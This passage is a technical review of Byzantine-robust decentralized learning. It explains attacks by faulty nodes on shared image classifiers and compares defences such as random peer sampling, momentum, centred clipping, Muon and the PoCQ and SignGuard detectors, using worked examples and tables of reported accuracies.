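In Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), a method from El Mrini and colleagues, each honest node requests models from s random nodes every round. If nodes accepted models they hadn't requested, Byzantine nodes could send false ones to every honest node in every round.

Random draws can still go badly. The aggregation rule must withstand the worst draw that any honest node makes during training, so El Mrini and colleagues define the *effective adversarial fraction* as

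(largest number of Byzantine models in any honest node's draw) ÷ (s + 1)

The numerator of the effective adversarial fraction is an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how many Byzantine models a node draws. The denominator is the number of models the node draws plus 1 for its own. In the main example, 10 of 100 nodes are Byzantine and each node draws 15 others. An average draw contains about 1.5 Byzantine models, but the upper limit is 7. The effective adversarial fraction is therefore 7/16, or about 0.44, which is more than four times the Byzantine fraction of the network.

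About one draw in 24,500 contains seven or more Byzantine models, but 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws in 200 rounds, so such a draw occurs in about half of all training runs. A draw with eight or more, at least half of the 16 models, occurs in about 2.6% of runs. With more than 10 Byzantine nodes, the estimated fraction exceeds one half, and robust aggregation loses its guarantee.

Larger networks need few extra requests. In the simulations, 30 requests per node are enough for a network of 100,000 nodes where 10% are Byzantine. By direct calculation, at least one honest node would still face a Byzantine majority in about 6% of 200-round runs. If neighbours were fixed and attackers could choose their positions, a node would need at least 20,000 neighbours to be sure of an honest majority.

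El Mrini and colleagues combined the random draws with nearest-neighbour mixing, followed by the trimmed mean. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 nodes, three of them Byzantine, and each node drew six models per round. The effective adversarial fraction was 3/7, or 0.43. Accuracy came close to 75% under the sign-flipping, *Fall of Empires* and *A Little Is Enough* attacks. Requesting models from all 19 other nodes gave no clear improvement.

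RPEL was also compared with CS₊, ClippedGossip and a rule that discards distant models, which all ran on fixed random networks carrying the same number of messages as RPEL. This comparison used MNIST, with *A Little Is Enough* and Dissensus instead of sign-flipping, and the results are given as curves of average and worst-node accuracy. RPEL's lead was largest when nodes had few neighbours. Its worst node consistently did better than the worst node on a fixed network, where Byzantine neighbours stay the same throughout training.

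The comparison probably overstates the benefit of random draws, because the aggregation rules differed too. The fixed-network rules also had to assume as many Byzantine neighbours as in RPEL's worst draw, which would be seven with 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, and about 15 neighbours each. But each honest node in a fixed network has only one set of neighbours, and the most exposed node usually has four or five Byzantine neighbours. Assuming seven, CS₊ would shorten the differences from 14 of about 15 neighbours, when shortening eight or ten would be enough.

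RPEL also requires that every node can reach all the others about equally easily. A sensor with a short radio range can't choose its neighbours at random from the whole network, so methods for fixed networks are still necessary.

### Choosing which nodes to corrupt

In a fixed network, an attacker gains from choosing its position. For example, taking over one end of the dumbbell's shared link splits the honest nodes into two groups that can no longer exchange models. In their experiments, however, Guo and colleagues placed Byzantine nodes at random, and Fang and colleagues used fixed positions without optimising them.

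*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* treats position as part of the attack. There are over two million ways to choose five nodes out of 50, far too many to test by training, so the study scores each choice using only the averaging weights. For each honest node and round, it calculates the share of influence that repeated averaging would pass on from the Byzantine nodes. It then sums these shares over all rounds and averages the sums over the honest nodes to get the score.

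The search starts with no Byzantine nodes and repeatedly adds the node that raises the score most. It then swaps single nodes in and out until no swap raises the score. The score counts indirect paths as well as direct links, so two well-connected nodes that influence the same neighbours may score lower than two that are far apart.

The experiments used MNIST with IID data, plain averaging and 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine. The six types of network had similar numbers of links, with about four or five neighbours per node. The table gives the average loss of accuracy among honest nodes after 30 rounds, in percentage points, over five runs:

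| Network | Random positions | Nodes with the most neighbours | Optimised positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring of ten small groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| Ten groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| A few nodes with very many neighbours | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 21.3 |
| Dense core with a sparse edge | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 |

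The network with a dense core seems much safer than the ring of groups when the Byzantine nodes are placed at random, but the difference almost disappears when their positions are optimised. Optimising the positions added 7.7 points to the loss in the network with a dense core. It made little difference in the network of ten well-linked groups, where most nodes are similarly placed. Corrupting the nodes with the most neighbours works well where a few nodes dominate, but is hardly better than picking nodes at random where links join only nearby nodes.

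In these tests, the experimenters drew one random direction at the start, and every Byzantine node added a large vector in that direction to its model in every round. This attack differs from both the Gaussian and the inverse-sign attack. Fresh Gaussian noise would partly cancel across nodes and rounds, but this vector accumulates. The size of the losses may therefore be different under the other attacks. The study also reports averages over honest nodes, which can hide a ruined model at one of them.

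Position can matter even more when nodes use a defence. The study tested the BALANCE defence on two of the networks that its designers, Fang and colleagues, had used. Four of the 20 nodes were Byzantine and planted a backdoor by training on images with a white square in one corner, labelled as zero. The table shows how often honest nodes' models then classified other digits with the square as zeros:

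| Network | Original positions | Optimised positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random links | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

The defence, the attack and the number of Byzantine nodes were the same in both columns. In a longer test of BALANCE with a smaller version of the fixed-direction attack, Byzantine nodes in the original positions caused little loss of accuracy, but the loss from nodes in the optimised positions kept growing over 300 rounds.

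## How the training method changes the damage

The median, Krum and the trimmed mean combine only the vectors that nodes send in the current round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any such rule can leave an error that more rounds of training cannot remove, even on IID data. Their main remedy is to change what the honest nodes send.

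### Small biases that add up

The proof compares two training problems, each with a single parameter, x. The honest problem has no Byzantine nodes, and a node's gradient is usually x, but an unusual batch occasionally gives a much lower value. In the attacked problem, honest nodes always compute x, and Byzantine nodes send the low value as often as it occurs by chance in the honest problem.

Suppose one message in 20 is x − 4.47 and the rest are x, so the average is x − 0.22. If every sender is honest, the low values are real information and the best x is 0.22, but if the low values are sabotage, the best x is 0. A server that ignores who sent each message receives the same numbers in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 0.11 in one of them.

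The honest and attacked problems differ only in which nodes send the low value: they change from round to round in the honest problem, while the same few always send it in the attacked one. In general, the loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times δσ²/h, where δ is the Byzantine fraction, σ² the variance of an honest gradient and h the curvature of the loss. The proof needs at least 4(1 + ln T) Byzantine nodes for T rounds, or 29 for 500 rounds, so it doesn't strictly cover most of the experiments described so far. *A Little Is Enough* exploits the same weakness in practice, with a small constant shift that stays within the spread of honest gradients.

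A record of the senders helps only if the same nodes stay Byzantine. If the Byzantine nodes can change every round, the bound applies to every method. In the CIFAR-10 test in *Fall of Empires*, false gradients replaced a new random selection of gradients each round, so a record would have been of little use.

### How momentum narrows the honest spread

With momentum, each honest node sends a running average v of its gradients. In every round it computes a new gradient g and updates

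v ← m·v + (1 − m)·g

where m is a number between 0 and 1. A gradient from k rounds ago then has weight (1 − m)mᵏ. If the sampling noise is independent between rounds and has variance s², the variance of v settles at

(1 − m)² × (1 + m² + m⁴ + …) × s² = (1 − m)/(1 + m) × s²

For m = 0.9, the factor is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053. The variance falls 19-fold and the standard deviation 4.4-fold, as if every node had used batches 19 times as large. With 30% of the nodes Byzantine, a one-sided attack could shift the median by 0.57s without momentum, but by only 0.13s with m = 0.9.

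Momentum averages out honest noise over time, but not a constant false shift. An attacker must therefore either shrink the shift to fit the narrower spread of honest updates or stand out. In the earlier example of a parameter with a weak gradient, reducing the noise enough required batches 108 times as large, more images than a node had. Momentum with m = 0.982 reduces the noise by the same amount without larger batches.

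Momentum relies on outdated gradients, because the model has changed since they were computed. The gradients in the average have a mean age of m/(1 − m) rounds, which is nine rounds for m = 0.9 and 99 for m = 0.99. Momentum also does not reduce lasting differences between nodes that hold different images.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that on IID data, momentum with a suitable aggregation rule removes the permanent error, as long as m is closer to 1 in longer runs. Constants aside, the bound on the squared gradient is proportional to √((1/n + δ)/T). With five Byzantine nodes among 25, 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so reaching the same bound takes six times as many rounds as without an attack.

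### Centred clipping

The same paper introduced centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's output v and computes

v + (1/n) × sum over all nodes of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is the vector from node i, ‖xᵢ − v‖ is its distance from v, and τ is the clipping radius, as in ClippedGossip. One node can move the result by at most τ/n.

In the five-node example from the start, the honest gradients average (3, −6), node E sends (−30, 60), and the plain average is (−3.6, 7.2). Suppose the previous output was (3, −5) and τ is 5. The four honest gradients each differ from the previous output by less than 5, so their differences stay unchanged. Node E's difference has length 72.9 and is scaled down to 5. The output is about (2.5, −4.9), which has the same signs as the honest average.

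The guarantee is loose. It covers Byzantine fractions up to 10%, and its constant is 4,000. At 10%, it allows an error of up to 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors.

The tests went beyond that range. They used ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes and batches of 32 images. Eleven nodes were Byzantine under the small reversal and five under the other attacks, which were *A Little Is Enough*, bit-flipping and false labels. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test. Under the small reversal and *A Little Is Enough*, it came very close to training without an attack. The paper gives these results only as curves.

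Without momentum, centred clipping also lost much accuracy to the *A Little Is Enough* attack, even though it starts from the server's previous output. That output doesn't record what each worker sent, so the impossibility proof still applies.

In another test without momentum, accuracy was good whether τ was 0.1, 10 or 1,000. Gradients of such a network normally have norms far below 1,000, so at that setting the rule probably clipped nothing and returned the plain average. If so, plain averaging can withstand the attack used, and the test is weak evidence that clipping helps.

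Clipping has a clearer advantage when there is no attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues made each MNIST digit half as common as the one before, shuffled the images among 16 nodes and used batches of one image. Rules based on the median or geometric median stopped at 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean had no such limit, because they let gradients from rare digits contribute.

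### Steps of a fixed length

Momentum changes what nodes send, but the server can also change how it uses the combined vector. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) have the server divide the aggregated momentum by its length before each step. The length of each step then equals the learning rate, so the nodes affect only its direction.

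MNIST was sorted by digit and split among 20 nodes, three of them Byzantine. In the "bit flipping" attack, each Byzantine node sent the negative of its own gradient. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing, followed by Krum, the geometric median or a coordinate-wise rule. All methods used a momentum coefficient of m = 0.9 and ran for 1,500 rounds.

| Server's step | Accuracy under bit flipping |
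| --- | --- |
| Momentum, constant learning rate | 76.5–78.8% |
| Momentum, falling learning rate | 81.8% |
| Normalised momentum, falling learning rate | 86.0–86.1% |

The ranges cover the three aggregation rules. The last two rows use the same form of learning-rate decay, so the gain of just over four points between them comes from normalisation, apart from any effect of tuning the initial rate separately. The constant-rate result is much less certain, because its 76.5% average has a standard deviation of 11.7 points over three runs.

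A reversed gradient tends to grow as the model gets worse on the attacker's images, and normalisation stops a longer combined vector from causing a larger step. It also restores the full step when the false vectors only shorten the combined vector. But it can't correct the direction, so if the combined vector points uphill, the model takes a full step uphill. Late in training, when the true gradient is small, normalisation also turns small errors into full steps, which is one reason to lower the learning rate over time.

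The advantage disappeared under the other two attacks on MNIST, where all methods scored between 88% and 96%. One attack used false labels. In the other, which Bolatov and colleagues call "mimic", the attackers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest average. This makes it an inverse-sign attack, not the copying attack usually called "mimic". The false vectors shrink with the honest average as training succeeds, which may be why normalisation made little difference.

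Some of the averages in that range, such as 95.2% and 91.9%, have standard deviations of about 4.5 points. They are consistent with some runs ending near 98% and others near 89%, as if the model lost one digit entirely in only some of the runs. The 86% under bit flipping is therefore close to what a model can reach without the digits held mainly by Byzantine nodes.

### A ranking that depends on the attack

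*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) applies momentum twice, so that each node keeps a running average of its running average. For m = 0.9, this lowers the noise variance about 38-fold, compared with 19-fold for a single average, but doubles the average age of the gradients to 18 rounds. Ordinary momentum with m = 0.949 would give the same noise reduction with almost the same delay, so the second average offers no clear benefit on this measure.

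The CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet-20 and 20 nodes, eight of them Byzantine. To save communication, each node sent only a tenth of the entries of each change. The table shows results for an uneven split of the images, with mixing followed by the geometric median. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached in 5,000 rounds, averaged over three runs. The last column gives accuracy under the worst attack. There is no worst-node accuracy because the server keeps a single model.

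| Method | No attack | Sign-flipping | Small reversal | *A Little Is Enough* | False labels | Worst of four attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BR-DIANA | 62.3% | 48.0% | 59.3% | 60.5% | 48.5% | 48.0% |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 64.2% | 63.1% | 26.8% | 42.8% | 51.7% | 26.8% |
| Single momentum | 72.6% | 65.3% | 27.4% | 20.2% | 66.1% | 20.2% |
| Double momentum | 75.8% | 68.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
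| Double momentum with correction | 79.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 64.2% | 59.4% |

BR-DIANA, which uses no momentum, ranks last under sign-flipping and first under *A Little Is Enough*. Single momentum ranks first under false labels but last by worst-attack accuracy. A paper that tested only sign-flipping would find single momentum three points behind double momentum, but the gap in the last column is 35 points. Ranking by accuracy lost would change the order again. Under sign-flipping, Byz-VR-MARINA lost only 1.1 points, while the most accurate method lost 8.5.

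The correction in the last row addresses delay. A node computes the gradient of its new batch at both the new and the old parameters and uses the difference to bring its running average up to date.

Most pairs of rows differ in more than momentum, because the methods also compress their messages differently. Single and double momentum are the cleanest comparison, since they share the same compression, m and aggregation rule. But on IID data, single momentum had slightly higher worst-attack accuracy under all three aggregation rules that Li and colleagues tested. Sampling noise is the main source of disagreement on IID data, so lower noise alone probably doesn't explain why double momentum did so much better on the uneven split.

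The best training method can also depend on the aggregation rule. With the trimmed mean on the same uneven split, plain double momentum had the highest worst-attack accuracy, at 56.3%, and the corrected version fell to 54.3%.

### Muon and a fivefold reversal

Muon is an optimiser (a method for turning gradients into steps) that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix acts along several independent directions, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the directions of the momentum matrix and sets all the strengths to roughly 1. As with normalised momentum, the size of the step does not depend on the overall length of the combined vector, but Muon also makes the step about equally strong along each direction within a layer.

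*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) tested the Muon optimizer on CIFAR-10, with the images split very unevenly among 25 nodes, five of them Byzantine in the attacked runs. In the main tests, the server averaged the nodes' momentum vectors in random pairs and took the geometric median of the results. With no attack, ResNet-18, an 11-million-parameter network, reached 88.0% accuracy after 500 rounds with Muon, but only 39.8% with ordinary gradient steps. When the Byzantine nodes sent −1 times the honest mean momentum, accuracy fell to 78.4% with Muon and 29.2% with ordinary gradient steps. Both lost about ten points, so Muon's lead under attack came almost entirely from faster training.

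A factor of −5 is a different test from −1 because, when a fifth of the nodes are Byzantine, the average changes sign at −4. With −1, the average is 0.6 times the honest mean, which Muon turns into a full step in the right direction. With −5, it is −0.2 times the honest mean, and Muon would take a full step in the wrong direction unless the geometric median prevented it.

In these tests, Malinovsky and colleagues used the same 20 honest nodes and the same data in every run, and changed only the five extra messages. In runs without an attack, those messages were copies of the honest mean.

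| Network and starting point | Optimiser | No attack | −5 × honest mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Tiny, untrained | Muon | 66.5% | 31.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, untrained | AdamW | 64.7% | 21.5% |
| ResNet-18, trained for 500 rounds | Muon | 91.4% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-18, trained for 500 rounds | Length normalisation per layer | 90.8% | 82.4% |

The comparison on ViT-Tiny, a small image-recognition transformer, doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser. The nodes sent momentum for Muon but raw gradients for AdamW, a widely used optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately. The ResNet-18 comparison is much cleaner because both methods started from the same ten trained models, with the same node momentum and matching batches. In that comparison, Muon's loss was 1.9 points smaller, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.3.

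Whether training began from scratch or from a trained model mattered far more. Under another attack, which pushes every parameter against the sign of the honest mean by about 13 honest standard deviations, the accuracy of ResNet-18 with Muon fell from 88.1% to 30.4% when training began from scratch. When a trained model was trained for 200 further rounds at a tenth of the learning rate, accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 83.7%.

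### Aggregation rule or optimiser

Bolatov and colleagues held the aggregation rule fixed and varied the optimiser, but their MNIST table includes neither plain averaging nor runs without an attack. It therefore can't show what the robust rules contributed. Malinovsky and colleagues varied both. These are their ResNet-18 results for the mild attack, with the momentum vectors averaged in pairs before each rule:

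| Rule | Ordinary steps, no attack | Ordinary steps, −1 × honest mean | Muon, no attack | Muon, −1 × honest mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 40.6% | 39.3% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| Geometric median | 39.8% | 29.2% | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| Centred clipping | 18.2% | 16.8% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.9% | 11.3% | 70.3% | 28.0% |
| Krum | 16.8% | 14.1% | 54.9% | 25.8% |

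Muon raised accuracy with every rule, but every robust rule was less accurate than averaging. With Muon, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points under averaging and by 42 points under the coordinate-wise median. Centred clipping, the best rule in the 2020 tests on IID data, was 13 points less accurate than averaging even without an attack. Momentum does not remove lasting differences between nodes, so clipping may have shortened honest vectors too.

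A stronger attack reversed the ranking of averaging and the geometric median. In every round, the attacker tried four false vectors on the geometric median, including −5 times the honest mean, and sent the one that pushed the output furthest against the honest mean. The optimiser was Muon throughout, so only the aggregation rule differed. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median. The geometric median was ten points less accurate than averaging under the mild attack but about 27 points more accurate under the strong one, although it still lost more than half its accuracy.

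### When more momentum hurts

Malinovsky and colleagues also varied the momentum of ResNet-18 trained with Muon, using the geometric median and a weaker version of the attack that pushes against the sign of the honest mean:

| m | No attack | Under attack | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.5% | 73.4% | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 88.0% | 74.0% | 14.0 |
| 0.97 | 78.3% | 51.0% | 27.3 |

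The loss grew with m, although a larger m should reduce the spread of the honest momentum vectors, which sets the size of the attack. With ordinary steps, accuracy under this attack was highest without momentum. This may be because the uneven data left a spread that momentum can't remove, while the delay momentum adds slowed training in a run of only 500 rounds.

In a similar test under bit flipping, Bolatov and colleagues found that values of m from 0.9 to 0.99 consistently beat all lower ones. Their runs were three times as long, and they tried several learning rates for each m. The Muon test kept the learning rate chosen for m = 0.9, so a poorly matched learning rate may explain some of the losses at other values.

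## Detecting noise by its size and reversal by its direction

The median and clipping limit the effect of a false update without identifying it as false. A detector checks whether each update is false and can suspend nodes that fail repeatedly. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) designed one, PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality), for hospitals that train a classifier together without a central server. PoCQ measures each update's size and direction, because added noise makes an update longer, while negation reverses it without changing its length.

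### One update, three versions

Suppose the median of the other nodes' updates is (2, −1, 2), which has length 3. An honest node computes the update (2, −2, 1). The table compares this update with two altered versions, one with the noise (6, 6, −2) added and one negated. The cosine is 1 if an update points the same way as the median, 0 if it is perpendicular and −1 if it points the opposite way.

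| Update | Vector | Length | Cosine with the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | (2, −2, 1) | 3 | 0.89 |
| With noise | (8, 4, −1) | 9 | 0.37 |
| Negated | (−2, 2, −1) | 3 | −0.89 |

Rejecting updates longer than 2.5 times the median's length catches the noisy update but misses the negated one. Rejecting updates with a negative cosine does the reverse. In a large model, independent noise is nearly perpendicular to everything else, so noise that triples an update's length cuts its cosine to about a third but rarely makes it negative.

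Abed and colleagues argue that no single number detects both attacks. In this example, distance from the median does detect both, at 1.4 for the honest update, 8.4 for the noisy one and 5.8 for the negated one. But real honest updates agree far less. In one of their tests, the average cosine between an honest update and the median was 0.23. If the update and the median both have length 1, the honest update is 1.24 from the median and its negation is 1.57 from it. An honest update 45% longer than the others would be as far away as the negated one, so a limit on distance would either accept reversed updates or reject honest nodes.

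*FedSV* (2025) also notes that sign-flipping is hard for some defences to detect because it preserves the size of the weights. In its tests, sign-flipping did more damage than the other two attacks, Gaussian noise and a backdoor.

### How PoCQ judges an update

In PoCQ, an update is the change in a node's model after five passes through its own images. A round goes as follows:

1. Each node publishes a digital fingerprint of its update, along with a *layer-norm profile*, which lists the length of the change in each of the model's four weight layers.
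2. A public rule assigns four to six validators to each node, and the node sends them its update.
3. Each validator compares the update with the others it holds, which are its own and those of the other nodes it has to judge. It divides the length of each layer's change by the median length for that layer. If the ratio is above 2.5 or below 0.1 in at least two layers, it rejects the update.
4. The validator also rejects the update if its cosine with the coordinate-wise median of the others is below −0.1.
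5. The validators vote, with more weight for those with a better reputation. If the update wins more than half the weight, it enters a weighted average, which changes the shared model.

All nodes therefore hold the same model, so worst-node accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. No validator needs test images or a view of the whole round. Nodes publish their fingerprints before revealing their updates, so an attacker can't adjust its update to fit the honest ones from the same round.

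Any node can also use the published profiles to check the part of a vote based on size. When three, six or nine of the 20 nodes voted against every update they judged, PoCQ expelled all of them without expelling any honest nodes.

The size test acts almost like a switch. If honest training changes the weights in a layer by a typical amount r, adding noise of standard deviation σ multiplies the length of that layer's change by

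√(1 + σ²/r²)

This passes 2.5 when σ reaches about 2.3r, however many weights the layer has. Abed and colleagues varied σ on non-IID data, with four of the 20 nodes adding noise:

| σ | Noisy updates kept out | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 2% | 74.7% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 74.6% |
| 0.002 | 13% | 76.3% |
| 0.004 | 93% | 76.8% |
| 0.008 | 100% | 77.2% |

They conclude that noise too weak to detect is too weak to matter. But accuracy without an attack was 77.6%, three points higher than with the weakest noise. Four nodes with σ = 0.0005 add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00005 to a plain average of 20 updates, which can hardly explain the difference. The difference more likely comes from variation between runs. If so, gaps of two or three points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

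### Results on PathMNIST

PathMNIST consists of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. The main tests used 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine, and ran for 50 rounds. In the Gaussian attack, Byzantine nodes added noise with σ = 0.004 to their updates, and in the inverse-sign attack they multiplied their updates by −1. Three other attacks hid false updates among the honest ones: *A Little Is Enough*; Min-Max, which keeps false updates as close to every honest update as honest updates are to one another; and the Fang attack, which the attacker optimises against a copy of the defence.

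*Precision* is the share of rejected updates that really were false. In both tables, the second and third columns describe PoCQ's detection, and the others give accuracy averaged over the last ten rounds. The first table is for non-IID data (a Dirichlet split with a = 0.5):

| Attack | False updates kept out | Precision | PoCQ | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
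| None | – | – | 77.6% | 77.6% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 45.5% |
| Added noise | 93% | 99% | 76.8% | 74.7% | 74.5% | 75.4% | 44.2% |
| Negation | 91% | 100% | 77.2% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 42.5% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0% | 0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 55.3% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 63% | 76.3% | 75.6% | 72.2% | 74.6% | 46.4% |
| Fang attack | 8% | 29% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 68.8% | 72.9% | 41.9% |

The second is for IID data:

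| Attack | False updates kept out | Precision | PoCQ | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 69.5% |
| Added noise | 100% | 100% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| Negation | 77% | 100% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 69.9% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 2% | 44% | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.1% |
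| Min-Max | 6% | 100% | 76.2% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 58.7% |
| Fang attack | 20% | 95% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 79.0% | 67.7% |

The median, trimmed mean and Krum had access to every update, and Krum and the trimmed mean also received the true number of attackers. PoCQ had neither advantage. On non-IID data, PoCQ's average over the six rows is 1.9 points above plain averaging, but about four fifths of that lead comes from the negation row. On IID data, it leads the trimmed mean by only 0.2 points.

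Negation hurt plain averaging much more on non-IID data than on IID data, with a drop of almost ten points instead of three. As in the FedLAW tests, negation on non-IID data impairs learning of the classes that the Byzantine nodes hold most of.

Each test mainly flagged the attack it was meant to detect. Under added noise, the size test raised about 5.3 flags per round and the direction test raised none. Under negation, the direction test raised 6.2 flags per round and the size test raised 0.4.

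The direction test missed nearly a quarter of the negated updates on IID data. Negating an update reverses the sign of its cosine, so a negated update passes the test whenever the original's cosine was 0.1 or less. As training converges, sampling noise makes up more of each honest update and their directions become less similar, which probably explains many of the misses. A negated update that is almost perpendicular to the others also does less harm.

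Precision can be high even when detection is poor. Under the Min-Max attack on IID data, PoCQ rejected only 12 of 200 false updates, but its precision was 100% because it rejected no honest ones. The paper's headline average precision, 58% on non-IID data and 88% on IID data, gives such results the same weight as those for the noise and negation attacks.

### When the reference itself turns

PoCQ withstood added noise even when 11 of the 20 nodes were Byzantine, with accuracy falling only from 77.2% to 73.1%. Noisy updates point in unrelated directions, so they can't form a false majority. With negation, accuracy was still 77.6% with eight Byzantine nodes but fell to 13.2% with ten, when PoCQ excluded 96% of honest updates.

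Byzantine nodes can form a majority in a small committee, and so control its median, before they form a majority in the whole network. Suppose an honest validator judges an honest node's update against the median of five updates, the validator's own and four drawn at random from the remaining nodes. At least three of the five come from Byzantine nodes in about 2% of cases if the network has four Byzantine nodes, 21% if it has eight and 38% if it has ten. Other validators can outvote a mistaken one, but each honest node the validators suspend raises the Byzantine share among the nodes that remain. Larger committees didn't prevent the collapse when half the nodes were Byzantine.

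### SignGuard counts the signs

An earlier detector, SignGuard, combined a size test with a count of signs. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, designed it for a server that receives gradients and doesn't know how many nodes are Byzantine. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It keeps the gradients whose length is between 0.1 and 3 times the median length.
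2. It picks a random tenth of the parameters and calculates, for each gradient, the proportions of positive, negative and zero entries.
3. It groups gradients with similar proportions and keeps the largest group.
4. It shortens any gradient that passed both tests to at most the median length, then averages them.

Counting signs can expose *A Little Is Enough*, because its uniform shift makes too many entries negative. An attacker who knew about the count could push half the entries up and half down, leaving the proportions of positive and negative signs almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues leave attacks adapted to their defence for future work.

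Negating an update swaps its proportions of positive and negative entries. In the three-parameter example, the honest update has two positive entries and the negated one has one. The swap cannot be detected from the proportions if they are equal, and in ResNet-18 they nearly are. Xu and colleagues therefore added SignGuard-Sim, a version that also groups gradients by cosine similarity.

The experiments trained ResNet-18 on IID CIFAR-10 data with 50 nodes, ten of them Byzantine. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and reversing nodes sent their own gradients multiplied by −1. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training. The trimmed mean and MultiKrum were given the number of attackers.

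| Rule | No attack | Pure noise | Added noise | Negation | *A Little Is Enough* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 93.2% | 44.5% | 46.3% | 79.6% | 55.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 74.2% | 68.3% | 71.4% | 70.8% | 27.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 93.2% | 89.6% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| MultiKrum | 93.1% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 42.6% |
| SignGuard | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
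| SignGuard-Sim | 93.2% | 92.5% | 91.4% | 92.5% | 92.6% |

Under negation, plain SignGuard kept 39% of the false gradients and only 69% of the honest ones. If all honest gradients were equal to g, the gradients it kept would average 0.75g, compared with 0.6g without a filter. SignGuard-Sim kept 10% of the false gradients and 76% of the honest ones, for an average of 0.94g. Against noise and negation, MultiKrum did as well without any sign statistics, but it was given the number of attackers.

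Xu and colleagues also tested the components of SignGuard-Sim separately. The grouping step alone reached 88.4% accuracy under pure noise but only 25.3% against gradients multiplied by −100. With the size test added, accuracy was 93.2% under noise and 92.4% against gradients multiplied by −3, the largest factor the size test allows.

The size test alone reached only 47.4% under pure noise, which is hard to explain. Noise with σ = 0.5 on 11 million parameters has a length of about 1,660. It could pass the test only if the median gradient were longer than 550, far more than is normal for such a network. The paper doesn't discuss this result, so the comparison is weak evidence about what the size test contributes.

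### What false alarms cost

A hospital that treats mostly one kind of patient can send updates that are unusually long or point away from the others. PoCQ allows for this by requiring two unusual layers before it excludes an update for its size and by accepting slightly negative cosines. On non-IID data without an attack, it excluded 0.5% of honest updates. VBFL and LBFL, two earlier systems in which validators retrain the models they evaluate, excluded 10% and 81%. VBFL scores an update by its accuracy on the validator's own data, which has the same problem as selecting models by local loss.

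If one false alarm meant permanent exclusion, even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would remove 22% of honest nodes after 50 rounds, assuming alarms occurred at random. Training would also lose each excluded node's images, which on non-IID data may be most of the examples of some class.

PoCQ therefore expels a node only for breaches that can be proved from the public record, such as copying another node's update or casting a vote that contradicts the published measurements. A rejected update only lowers the node's reputation, which starts at 0.5 and doesn't change for the first five rounds. After that, three rejections in a row suspend a new node for five rounds, while a node with a perfect reputation can have five rejections in a row without being suspended. Each further suspension lasts twice as long as the one before.

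Over the five non-IID attack experiments, PoCQ suspended eight of 20 Byzantine nodes and four of 80 honest ones. VBFL excluded 12 Byzantine and 25 honest nodes, and LBFL excluded 12 Byzantine and 42 honest nodes. PoCQ's lower count of suspended attackers matters less than it seems, because a Byzantine node that escapes suspension still faces both tests in every round.

Temporarily suspending honest nodes can still do damage. In one test, six nodes voted dishonestly and four others used the Fang attack. PoCQ expelled the six, but it also suspended four honest nodes and left the four attackers active. The attackers' share of the active nodes rose from 20% to 40%, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

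### From the laboratory to real networks

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences under the same conditions. Their average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% under Gaussian noise and 54.2% under sign-flipping, but 70.1% under *A Little Is Enough*. Simple attacks are therefore still worth testing, although little can be inferred about the best defences from an average. Some of the 17 were designed against backdoors, so there is no reason to expect them to resist noise.

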